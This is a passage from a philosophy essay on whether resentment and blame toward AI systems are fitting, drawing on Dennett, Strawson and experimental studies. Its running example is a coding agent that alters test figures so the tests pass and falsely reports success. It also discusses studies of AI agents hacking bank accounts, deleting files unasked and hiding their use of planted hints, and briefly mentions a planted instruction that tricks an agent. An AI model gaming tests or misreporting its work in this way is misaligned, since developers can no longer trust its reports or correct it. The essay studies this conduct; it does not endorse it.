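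Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a "partial" intentional stance toward AI. The recordings alone are weak evidence for this, because a smaller late response to the AI's irony could mean either that a reader ascribes less intention to the AI or that she recognises its intention more easily. The response was also smaller among participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers take this to mean that those participants found the irony easier to understand.

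The classifications are more informative, but they measure *communicative intention*, which here means whether the speaker meant the reply ironically. Someone who says that the AI misunderstood may still be taking the intentional stance, by attributing a mistaken belief to it.

The study did not measure blame, but one of its questions comes close to measuring quality of will. When participants called a reply ironic, they also said whether it was sarcastic or humorous, and their answers did not differ significantly between the AI and the human. Once people thought the AI meant the irony, they may have been about as ready to think it was mocking someone as they were with the human, though the study was too small to show that they were equally ready. Participants also read scripted exchanges between others, and might react differently if an AI mocked them.

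### Early experiments on blaming machines

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) distinguished two dimensions on which people perceive minds. *Agency* covers capacities such as planning and self-control, while *experience* covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Agency is closer to the intentional stance, because seeing something as planning means crediting it with aims.

Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked whether people ascribe guilty states of mind to machines, such as knowing that an action will do harm. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of the public desire to punish AI, reports that participants agreed that a robot literally knew harm would occur and rejected the suggestion that "knew" was only a metaphor. Ascribing knowledge to the robot is part of taking the intentional stance toward it. The study also asked directly about blame.

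Accounts differ on how much participants blamed the robot. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that they blamed it less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment, but reports relatively similar blame for all three. Results for self-driving cars also vary. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations tested.

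Some studies of self-driving cars did not separate blame from a wish to punish. Ungless and colleagues point out that Waytz and colleagues measured blame after an accident partly by asking what each party deserved. Waytz and colleagues asked whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed", but someone might want to destroy a dangerous car without blaming it.

Lima and colleagues asked participants directly about punishing AI systems for harm. Participants said they wanted to punish the systems but doubted that doing so would work as retribution or deterrence. They thought punishment could only reform the system, much as feedback corrects a model. This view of punishment is compatible with Strawson's objective stance, which includes managing and training people.

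Ferdig and Mishra found a less deliberate response in a money-sharing game. When participants discovered that a computer had cheated them of a fair share, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Their sacrifice suggests that they wanted to get back at it, but it isn't a direct measure of how they felt.

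Bigman and others (2023) found that people feel less outrage over discrimination by algorithms than by humans. Outrage on behalf of someone else is close to what Strawson called indignation. People may feel less of it when an algorithm discriminates because they don't think the algorithm despises anyone. If so, their outrage depends on the aims they ascribe to the algorithm or person.

### An AI that chooses its own means

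Carro and Lagnado asked British and American participants about an AI agent that hacks bank accounts. In their first study, a user tells the AI to make money and the AI decides on its own to hack the accounts, much as the coding agent decided to edit the tests. Fifty people rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also considered the AI more of a cause and better able to foresee the outcome.

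A second study, of about 160 people, varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. Another repeats the scenario from the first study. In the last, the AI forms its own plan to gain influence in society, decides it needs money for this, and hacks the accounts. The table gives the average ratings.

| Version | Cause: AI / user | Foresight: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
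|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 52 / 81 | 47 / 87 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 69 / 42 | 74 / 50 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 69 / 41 | 73 / 49 |

The AI carried out the hacking in every version, but people blamed it much less when it was following instructions. They distinguished blame from causation, rating the AI that followed instructions about 15 points higher as a cause than for blame. Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its means made almost no difference.

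Of the three ratings in the table, foresight is closest to the intentional stance because it concerns what the AI could have expected to happen. Average foresight and blame rose together when the AI chose its own means. But the researchers had varied the AI's independence, which could have raised each rating separately. The stories also described the AI's choices and, in the last version, its reasons, so participants did not have to decide for themselves whether to explain its behaviour by aims.

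Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. People assigned more causality and blame to the human than to the AI, even when both made the same decision or performed the same action. In another experiment, adding the developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but not the AI. This suggests that people were not simply treating the AI as a stand-in for the company that made it. None of these ratings measured anger or a wish to punish.

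### Jurors who may not blame the machine

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide legal fault for an accidental harm among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Each juror considered two of four stories. The four stories were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

The researchers used "fault" to mean something narrower than resentment. They taught the jurors to ask whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Even so, of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors did so in 37.1% of the judgments about lost data but only 9.5% of those about the weight-loss plan.

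Some jurors assigned fault to the AI itself. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but thought the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

At the end, the jurors rated the minds of the AI systems they used in daily life. These ratings were barely related to the fault they had assigned to the AI. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no association, was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience. Both 95% intervals include zero, and neither reaches 0.3. This conflicts with a 2024 study by Joo. According to Carro and Lagnado, that study found that perceiving a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

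The two results may be compatible, because Nguyen's jurors rated the AI systems they use every day rather than the one in the story. A juror might think that her own chatbot doesn't plan but that the system that deleted the files had a plan. Two-thirds of the participants also gave these everyday systems zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in experience to compare with fault. Nguyen's finding still counts against the idea that people blame an AI mainly because they see AI systems in general as having minds.

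The next stage tested whether blaming the AI is just a way of blaming the company. The researchers told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each given the victim of the manuscript leak 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which left the company with less fault than before.

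If jurors had been using "the AI" as another name for the company, they should have responded like the first of these three. But in 71 of the 97 judgments where jurors had given the AI some fault, they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Some of these jurors were only scaling up the other shares, but in 26 of the 95 judgments where the calculation was possible, the victim or the user received more fault than scaling up would have given them. So jurors often treated the AI's fault as separate from the company's, though their answers do not show whether they were angry with either.

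### Politeness and apologies

Experiments on gratitude are harder to interpret. In a 1999 study that Rao and colleagues describe, Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings on that same computer than on another computer or a paper questionnaire. They seem to have avoided criticising the computer directly, but they may have been polite out of habit rather than grateful.

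*Who's Sorry Now (2025)* studied which kinds of apology people prefer from chatbots based on language models. Participants rated the chatbots' agency at 3.77 on average, which the study calls moderate, and their control over and responsibility for their actions at 2.53. The two ratings came from different sets of questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive. In their written explanations, about 30% of participants described chatbots as unconscious machines incapable of real understanding or moral responsibility. Someone with this view could still prefer an explanation of the chatbot's mistake to a routine "sorry", because the explanation may help her avoid the same problem. Her preference would not show that she had resented the chatbot or forgiven it.

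### Whether people can help blaming an AI

These experiments suggest that people can often refrain from blaming an AI, at least when they make a considered judgment about someone else's loss. Most of Nguyen's jurors assigned the AI no fault in either story. Detachment may be harder in the moment, especially for the person harmed, as it was for the people who paid to punish the cheating computer. The developer has lost an afternoon and perhaps some customers, and we cannot infer how angry she will be from mock jurors who read about a stranger's lost files. A better experiment would let people work with an agent that secretly alters their tests, ask them to explain and predict its behaviour, and record how angry they feel with the agent and, separately, with its maker.

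Even that experiment could not establish whether anger at the agent is fitting. It would show that people see disregard in what the agent did, but they could be mistaken. Carro and Lagnado found that people blame a human more than an AI for the same act. The ratings would look the same whether people were prejudiced in the AI's favour or correctly recognised that it is less fit to be blamed.

A defender of Dennett might claim that human practice helps determine what counts as disregard. If so, surveys would be more direct evidence about fittingness. But people do not yet seem to share a settled practice for AI. In the story about the lost data, more than a third of the jurors' judgments assigned the AI some fault, and the rest assigned it none.

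## Dennett's conditions for moving from intentional system to person

To be accountable for the wrong invoices, the coding agent must be more than a system whose behavior we can predict from its aims. *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) sets out what else Dennett thought accountability requires. It starts with two notions of a person. A metaphysical person is roughly an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, while a moral person is one who is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. Someone can seem to be a person in the first sense but not the second. When we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable, but unless his condition is severe, we still deal with him much as before.

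Dennett discusses six conditions and considers each of them necessary for being a person in the moral sense:

1. It is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
3. We take a certain stance toward it.
4. It can reciprocate, by taking that stance toward others.
5. It can communicate verbally.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which he comes to identify with self-consciousness.

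The first three conditions depend on one another and together define an intentional system. Each later condition presupposes the ones before it, so a system can meet the earlier conditions without meeting the later ones.

### From potted ivy to beliefs about beliefs

The first three conditions exclude very little. Someone who supposes that a potted ivy "wants" light and "expects" to find some around a corner can predict that it will grow that way. A grower can "trick" an apple tree into blossoming in late autumn by lighting a small fire under it, as if the tree thought it was spring. Dennett would rather call such a tree a negligible intentional system than draw a line above which beliefs become real. The coding agent meets the conditions far more clearly than the ivy, because the developer can predict its detours and workarounds from its aims.

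Treating something as a person is not enough to make it one, although the third condition sounds as if it were. Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, objects that the Jews in Nazi Germany were persons whatever stance their rulers took toward them. By the same reasoning, a company cannot turn its chatbot into a person by persuading customers to treat it as one. The stance has to succeed when we take it, and moral personhood also requires the other conditions.

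Reciprocity is the first condition that narrows the field. A *first-order* intentional system has beliefs and desires but none about beliefs and desires. A *second-order* system has beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires, its own or someone else's, and a *third-order* system adds one more layer:

- First order: the agent wants the tests to pass.
- Second order: the agent wants the developer to believe that the tests pass.
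- Third order: the agent wants the developer to believe that it wants the invoices to be right.

Dennett follows Lloyd Morgan's canon, which he takes to mean that we should ascribe the simplest, lowest-order states that account for the behaviour. A dog that begs for supper may want his master to know he is hungry, but we can predict his behaviour just as well by supposing only that he thinks begging makes his master feed him.

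Deception is better evidence of higher-order intentions, because the victim acts on a false belief rather than on the facts. Dennett's friend Peter Ashley was sitting in a chair that his dog wanted. When whimpering didn't get him to move, she scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out, which is a third-order intention. But if scratching usually got the door opened, she may only have learned that it makes him walk to the door. That explanation would not have worked if she had instead run to the window and growled at nothing.

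The same doubt applies to the coding agent's false report. If training rewarded reports that all tests pass, the agent may produce them out of habit, as the dog may scratch the door. The developer would have better evidence that the agent meant to mislead if it also wrote a comment above the altered figures saying that the tax rates had changed, because that comment helps only if a reader draws the wrong conclusion. But programmers often explain their changes, so the comment could also be a habit. She would have to check whether the agent adds false comments only when it expects someone to review the file.

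An agent that makes false reports out of habit may still be a second-order intentional system. Some birds that nest near the ground feign a broken wing to draw predators away. The behaviour is rigid, and the bird does not think it through, but it evolved because it gives predators a false belief. Dennett therefore counts the bird as a second-order intentional system as much as any human being. If training reinforced the agent's false reports because human raters believed them, its habit has the same kind of explanation.

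### Tests of reasoning about beliefs

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, ran something close to Dennett's deception test on language models. They gave each model a goal such as making one character believe that an object is in the kitchen when it is elsewhere. The model could not tell the characters anything, so it had to move objects and send people in and out of rooms so that what they saw would lead them to the intended beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both models and people.

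These results are purely behavioural. The characters always went where the model sent them, and the researchers supplied the goals, so the experiment shows that a model can plan to deceive but not that it would want to. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues note that shortcuts could explain some of the successes.

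Shortcuts are also a problem for tests that ask questions about nested beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched together as someone moved the cake, that one event is enough to answer the question. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026) counted how many separate events a question depends on. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 3 of the 120 questions that name four beliefs depend on four different events. This makes some perfect scores on Hi-ToM less impressive. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, using a method that constructs each character's view from the previous one.

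You et al. then wrote questions that need a separate event for every belief. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief, 44.6% on those with two nested beliefs and 20.0% on those with four. With extended reasoning, the last figure rose to 60.5%. People scored about 9% on questions with four or five beliefs, although they could not reread the stories.

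Dennett's orders run one higher than these figures, because he also counts the mental state of whoever is answering. A model that believes that Amy thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the box has a third-order belief. The drop at four nested beliefs therefore comes at the fifth order, well above the third order that Dennett requires for communication. People who fail these puzzles can still talk to one another, so failing them is weak evidence that a speaker lacks third-order intentions.

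In two smaller open models, You and colleagues also looked at what caused the errors. When a question named four beliefs, 75% of the wrong answers from one model, Gemma 4 31B, would have been right if the question had stopped earlier, for example after Carol. The researchers then blocked the models' access to single paragraphs of the story. These errors depended mostly on the paragraph that answered the shorter question, which is evidence from inside the models that they were tracking too few beliefs.

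### What Grice's analysis of meaning requires

Dennett thinks verbal communication takes more than producing sensible sentences. He relies on Grice's early analysis, which requires a speaker to intend that the hearer respond in a certain way, recognise this intention, and respond because of that recognition. The intention to be recognised is third-order, because the speaker *intends* the hearer to *recognise* that the speaker *intends* something. To show why Grice included it, Dennett describes a father who leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. He wants his wife to form a belief about their daughter, which is a second-order intention. But his plan works even if she never suspects he was involved, so he has not told her anything. That is why Dennett thinks verbal communication depends on reciprocity, and not the other way round.

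Hardly anyone is aware of having such complicated intentions. Someone who says he will be late for supper would deny meaning anything so devious. Dennett keeps the analysis anyway and calls the intentions unconscious. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he says the analysis describes "an order which is there" in what people do, whether or not they are aware of it.

In 1976 Dennett thought nobody communicated with computers in this sense. A programmer who sends instructions in Fortran, an early programming language, gets results without the machine having to recognise her intentions. He left open whether that would change, and for the developer it has. When she writes "make sure the tests pass", she relies on the agent to work out that she wants a correct function, and things go wrong when it makes the tests pass without writing one.

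It is harder to say whether the agent means anything by its replies. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly describes a tension. Nothing in a chatbot's design gives us reason to credit it with beliefs or intentions, yet chatbots hold capable conversations, which Gricean theories explain by beliefs and intentions. Connolly told a chatbot that he was delighted when a film's credits started rolling, and it replied as if it understood that he had disliked the film. On Grice's account, he can imply this only if his hearer supposes that he believes it. If chatbots have no beliefs, he implied nothing, even though he spoke as he would have to a friend.

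Dennett can avoid this result by rejecting the first claim, since he thinks successful prediction is reason enough to credit a system with beliefs. But to credit a chatbot with meaning what it says, he needs third-order ascriptions to improve the predictions. The developer could test this by telling the agent on one job that only a program searching for the word "pass" will read its report, and on another that she will read it herself. An agent that wants her to recognise its intentions has a reason to explain itself to her but not to the program. If it writes the same report both times, we can predict its behaviour just as well by assuming only that it finishes jobs with a report.

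### Being able to give one's reasons

Dennett says the first five conditions already have a place in ethics. The philosopher John Rawls imagined rational, self-interested parties who reason about one another's desires and beliefs and agree on principles of justice. Dennett concludes that justice is a norm for dealings between persons, much as truth is a norm for belief. But this does not settle when we may hold someone responsible for departing from the norm.

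Dennett draws on Anscombe to argue that I am responsible for an action under a particular description only if I was aware of it under that description. The coding agent may have registered that it was "updating two values" without registering that it was "falsifying a test". Awareness matters because it puts me in a privileged position to say what I was doing and answer questions about my reasons. Without that position, there is no special reason to ask me. Only someone who can give and take reasons can be argued out of a course of action, so Dennett thinks that anyone who cannot listen to reason in some matter is not responsible for it. He adds that people can also be responsible for foreseeable consequences they should have been aware of.

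Researchers have tested whether models have anything like this privileged position. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make a decision and explain it, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

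score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 79 with them, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations also helped observers more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger, so an observer has some reason to ask the model itself.

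But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Other findings are less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used hints planted in their prompts but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning. It describes the evidence of privileged access as mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model asked to report its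 "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the same text guesses the temperature just as well.

Answering someone's reason for a choice should also affect the choice. Rastogi (2026) tested this on small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* When a model rejected an option because its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. In one run, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but this did not hold up in a run with other models. The clearest effect was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often beside the option the model had rejected than beside one it had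 not mentioned.

The developer could try something similar. If the agent says it changed the expected figures because they were out of date, she can show it the current tax table, which proves the original figures were right. An agent that responds to reasons should restore them. To check that it is not just reacting to any mention of the file, she should also mention the file in a remark that has no bearing on the figures.

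### Reports about internal states

A model's explanations of its own behaviour might predict that behaviour and still come from general knowledge of how such models behave. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports changed too. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept that Lindsey had added to their activations about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an added concept when none had been added.

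Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Anscombe's concern with what someone meant to do. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model described the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the transcript. The second account was still wrong, because the model had not chosen the word. Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable.

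Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than a change to their internal states. Singh and colleagues could not run the same check on the Claude models Lindsey had tested. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where the model locates that intervention.

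Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports alone could never settle the question. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold might be right every time without representing its own states. This matters a great deal to critics who think that introspection, or responsibility, depends on how a system produces its behaviour, but less to Dennett, who doubts that a system must represent its beliefs and intentions internally before we can justifiably ascribe them. For his purposes, it would help a great deal if the agent could reliably tell the developer more about its reasons than anyone else could. The results of Mayne and colleagues, though behavioural, are directly relevant to whether an agent can do this.

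The privilege may also be short-lived, because in a new conversation the agent has only the saved notes and the changed files, which the developer can read herself.

### Wanting to have a different will

Dennett's last step comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons have *second-order volitions*, meaning that they want a particular desire of theirs to be the one that moves them to act. An addict who wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean has a second-order volition, even if he fails. Someone who wants to feel a craving for heroin just to know what it is like, but hopes never to act on it, has only a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*, and he counts animals and small children as wantons.

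Dennett argues that second-order volitions require self-consciousness. To change what you want, you have to treat yourself as you would treat someone else, by asking for your reasons and offering yourself arguments, threats or bribes. You can do this only if you can become aware of what you want. Taking a pill that changes your desires doesn't count, because it bypasses your reason.

Language models have some of what these conditions require. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes work in which models trained to make risky decisions could report this tendency when asked. Lindsey found that a model told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly than one told not to think about them. But a model can describe a tendency without wanting to be rid of it, and the model in Lindsey's experiment was following an instruction.

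Suppose the developer finds that her agent has left a note for later sessions: "Do not edit the tests, even if the repair keeps failing." The agent would be influencing its future behaviour by giving itself a reason, which is more like persuading itself than like taking a pill. If she had asked for a list of lessons learned, the note would show little more than that the agent follows instructions. The note would be stronger evidence if the agent wrote it unasked, after noticing its own tendencies, and if later sessions followed it even when editing the tests was the easiest way to finish.

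Even then, behaviour might not be enough for Dennett. He allows the intentions behind speech to be unconscious, and the bird's deception needs no thought at all. Self-persuasion is the one case where he says the order "cannot be there" without episodes of conscious thought. A coding agent can write out an argument with itself before it acts, but this does not show that any conscious thought took place. Dennett is much closer to his critics on this condition than on the other five.

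### Why meeting the conditions would not settle it

Young denies that all the conditions are even necessary. He imagines Grundy, who has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs and kills people because he takes them for hostile machines. Young thinks we would still hold Grundy accountable. But Grundy's mistake seems more like a reason to treat him as dangerously deluded than a reason to resent him, so the example does little to weaken Dennett's claim. Young also points out that we blame corporations and hold employers strictly liable for injuries without asking about higher-order intentions. These practices show that people can have good reasons to assign liability to something that is not a person in Dennett's sense.

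Dennett denies that the six conditions are sufficient. He argues that being a person is an ideal that humans only approximate. Nobody is perfectly rational or just, so nothing would meet the conditions if we applied them strictly, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary. He therefore treats the metaphysical and moral notions of a person as two unstable resting points on one continuum. A language model that scored better on reasoning about beliefs, or gave a more accurate account of its own reasons, would move along that continuum, but there is no non-arbitrary point at which it would become a person.

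He adds that we are least sure that we are dealing with a person when it matters most, after someone has done wrong. To blame someone fully, we need evidence that he did wrong, knew it was wrong and did it of his own free will. But if justice is a norm for dealings between persons, the same evidence counts against his being a person. Dennett says that nothing could settle such doubts, and that we cannot tell even in our own cases whether we are persons.

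This seems overstated as an account of ordinary blame. If a colleague had knowingly falsified the tests, the developer would resent him without wondering whether he was a person, because years of mostly decent dealings with him would have settled that. She has much less evidence about the agent. If she could prove that it knew the figures were wrong, understood that she would rely on them and had no excuse, she would have the strongest possible case that it had wronged her. But she could also read the same evidence as showing that the norms between persons had never guided its behavior.

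## Whether language models are exempt from resentment

Someone who wants to talk the developer out of her anger could offer an excuse or claim an exemption. If a stranger had hidden an instruction in the project for any AI system that read it to change the two expected figures, "it was tricked" would excuse this edit but leave her free to resent the next one. But nobody tricked the agent in the invoice case, and it had the right answers in front of it. A more likely plea is "it's only a language model", which claims an exemption, as "she's only a child" does.

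We can exempt something from resentment and still treat it as an agent. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, gives the example of children on a playground, who are agents but whom we are reluctant to hold morally responsible. Dogs playing in a park may also be agents of some sort, and they follow rules of a kind, though not moral ones. Delon thinks only moral agents are open to reactive attitudes. The developer can therefore accept the plea and still predict the agent's behavior from its aims.

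The plea "It's only a language model" still needs an explanation of which feature of language models makes resentment unfitting. The same problem arises with small children, who can show real ill will, as Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, a set of course notes on Watson. Strawson can't explain why we exempt them by saying that they aren't responsible, because on his account, being responsible just is being someone toward whom people take the participant stance.

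### Character, judgement and regard

The philosopher Fabio Tollon argued in 2022 that AI systems are exempt and that people are right to take the objective stance toward them. He relied on David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three senses, each with its own emotional responses:

- *Attributability*: an act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, meaning what they care about and are committed to. We respond with admiration or disdain.
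- *Answerability*: someone is answerable for an act that reflects their judgement, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. The typical responses are pride and regret, which people mostly feel about their own decisions.
- *Accountability*: someone is accountable for an act that shows how far they took other people's interests into account. We respond to a poor showing with resentment or indignation.

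Shoemaker's treatment of psychopaths shows that someone can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. If a psychopath cheats a widow out of her savings, we can despise him for caring only about money, and we can ask why he chose her. But resentment may be out of place if he cannot appreciate why it was wrong to treat her that way. He is then responsible in the first two senses and exempt in the third, which would explain why people feel so ambivalent about psychopaths. A language model might likewise be exempt in only one sense, so Tollon had to argue for exemption in each sense separately.

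He denied attributability on the grounds that AI systems don't care about anything and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. The origin of the values is a weak reason by itself, since people get many of their values from their parents and we still attribute their acts to them. The claim that AI systems don't care about anything is a stronger reason, but it is less obvious now than it was in 2022. The work on personas that Beckmann and Butlin describe has found fairly stable traits and preferences in language models, and a developer can usefully call an agent careless. Saying that the agent cares about anything is a further claim. People who care about something usually attend to it unprompted, give up other things for it, and mind when they lose it. An agent that takes long detours to make tests pass shows some of this, but a preference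 for passing tests gives us very little character to disdain.

On answerability, Tollon distinguished explaining an output from justifying it. A medical AI system might explain technically how it reached a diagnosis, but the doctor has to justify the treatment. Tollon also discussed Daniel Tigard's idea of "technological answerability", which requires only that a system recognise and meet people's demands for answers. A streaming service might satisfy you by explaining that it recommended a series because of what you watched last week, or because of a sponsorship deal, without justifying the recommendation.

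This part of the argument is now the most dated, because language models offer justifications as well as technical explanations. It is doubtful how far those reasons guide what a model does, but the results of Mayne and colleagues make it hard to maintain that asking a model for its reasons is always a mistake.

Tollon's discussion of accountability is the most relevant to resentment. He imagines his phone crashing while he is ordering running shoes on special offer. His frustration makes sense because the crash interfered with something he wanted. But anger at a wrongdoer also tends toward retaliation, and taking revenge on a phone would be absurd. That kind of anger is fitting only when someone has shown poor regard, which requires an ability to weigh other people's interests. Tollon thinks current AI systems lack this ability. He adds that they can't take the perspective of anyone they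 harm, so they could never understand that person's complaint.

He limits the claim to existing systems, and it needs more support for language models than for phones. A model can list the customers whom a wrong invoice would hurt and then change its plan. If that still doesn't count as weighing their interests, we need to know what is missing, and there are at least four candidates.

### A complaint that the agent cannot take up

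Watson suggested that resentment is partly a form of *moral address*, a demand that the wrongdoer acknowledge what he did or answer for it. Such a demand is pointless if the wrongdoer can't understand it.

Macnamara gives the full argument in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*. A radio broadcast is for anyone who cares to listen, but a parent's demand that her children clean their rooms is addressed to the children. If their grandmother cleans the rooms instead, the demand has not achieved its aim. Macnamara thinks blame is directed at the wrongdoer in the same way. Its aim is *uptake*, the wrongdoer's sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically by feeling guilty, apologising and making amends. Only someone capable of guilt can respond like this, so only such a person can be a suitable target of blame.

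Macnamara argues that resentment is a form of communication even when people keep it to themselves. She compares it to a "No Trespassing" sign, which is already a message while it is still in the garage. The sign's function is to keep people off the lawn, because earlier signs did so often enough for people to go on making them. Similarly, she argues, resentment has the function of making wrongdoers feel guilty, because it has often done so and the apologies and amends that followed helped to hold communities together.

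If the developer sends the agent an angry message, it will probably apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), doubt that such replies count as uptake. In one of their examples, a user opens a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that its wrong answer the other day cost them $130. Copilot replies that it is really sorry, understands how frustrating this can be and wants to help make things right, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had given that answer.

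Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind. Someone who makes one accepts responsibility for the wrong, shares the moral principle he broke, commits to not doing it again and feels sorrow or guilt. A bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold has almost none of these features. A chatbot's apology sounds better because it fits the occasion, but Magnus and colleagues think it does no more than the recording.

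They also consider whether we could treat these apologies as useful make-believe, as Mallory suggests for a chatbot's statements. If a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, pretending that some stars form a hunter helps you find something real. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can also help you learn about the world, but if you pretend that it apologises, you learn only about an imaginary, contrite chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when they had made none. The developer could then learn from an apology that something serious had gone wrong.

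Part of their case is that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which a follower of Dennett would reject. But the Copilot example is damaging even if chatbots have both, because a system that apologises for whatever you accuse it of is not acknowledging a fault.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, people who talk in order to understand each other implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is appropriate and that they mean it. Others can challenge each of these claims. Monti thinks chatbots can perform this kind of conversation without really taking part, because they have no shared life with others and no inner life to back the claims. He gives the example of a company that bans its chatbot from using certain words, a rule the chatbot can't break,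 contest or revise.

A chatbot can, however, write a good argument against such a ban if asked. Monti could answer that the argument doesn't affect what the chatbot does next, whereas an employee who finds a rule unjustified can break it or resign. This version of the objection applies more closely to the coding agent, which can write that honest tests matter and then alter one.

Watson's worry about extreme evil comes up again here. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) explains his argument that Strawson's theory, with moral address added, would have to treat extreme evil as its own excuse, since a murderer whom no moral appeal could reach would be exempt. Watson's example was Robert Harris. His crimes horrify people, but their response becomes more complicated when they hear about his childhood. Holton notes that moral address doesn't explain this change either. Whether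 we can reach Harris depends on what he is like now, and learning how he became that way doesn't change whether we can.

Harris's childhood prompts the thought "No wonder!", and people can think this without giving up their horror. The developer may think the same if she learns that training rewarded the agent whenever the tests passed. But the people judging Harris already have reason to think that he is the kind of being whose acts can show contempt for others, and she has no such reason in the agent's case.

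One reply is that resenting a wrongdoer means seeing him as someone who understood, when he acted, that other people had claims on him, whether or not he can still listen. This explains how we can resent a hardened murderer or someone who has died. On this view, the developer needs to find out whether the agent understood, while editing the file, that she was entitled to honest tests, and its apology matters only as evidence about that.

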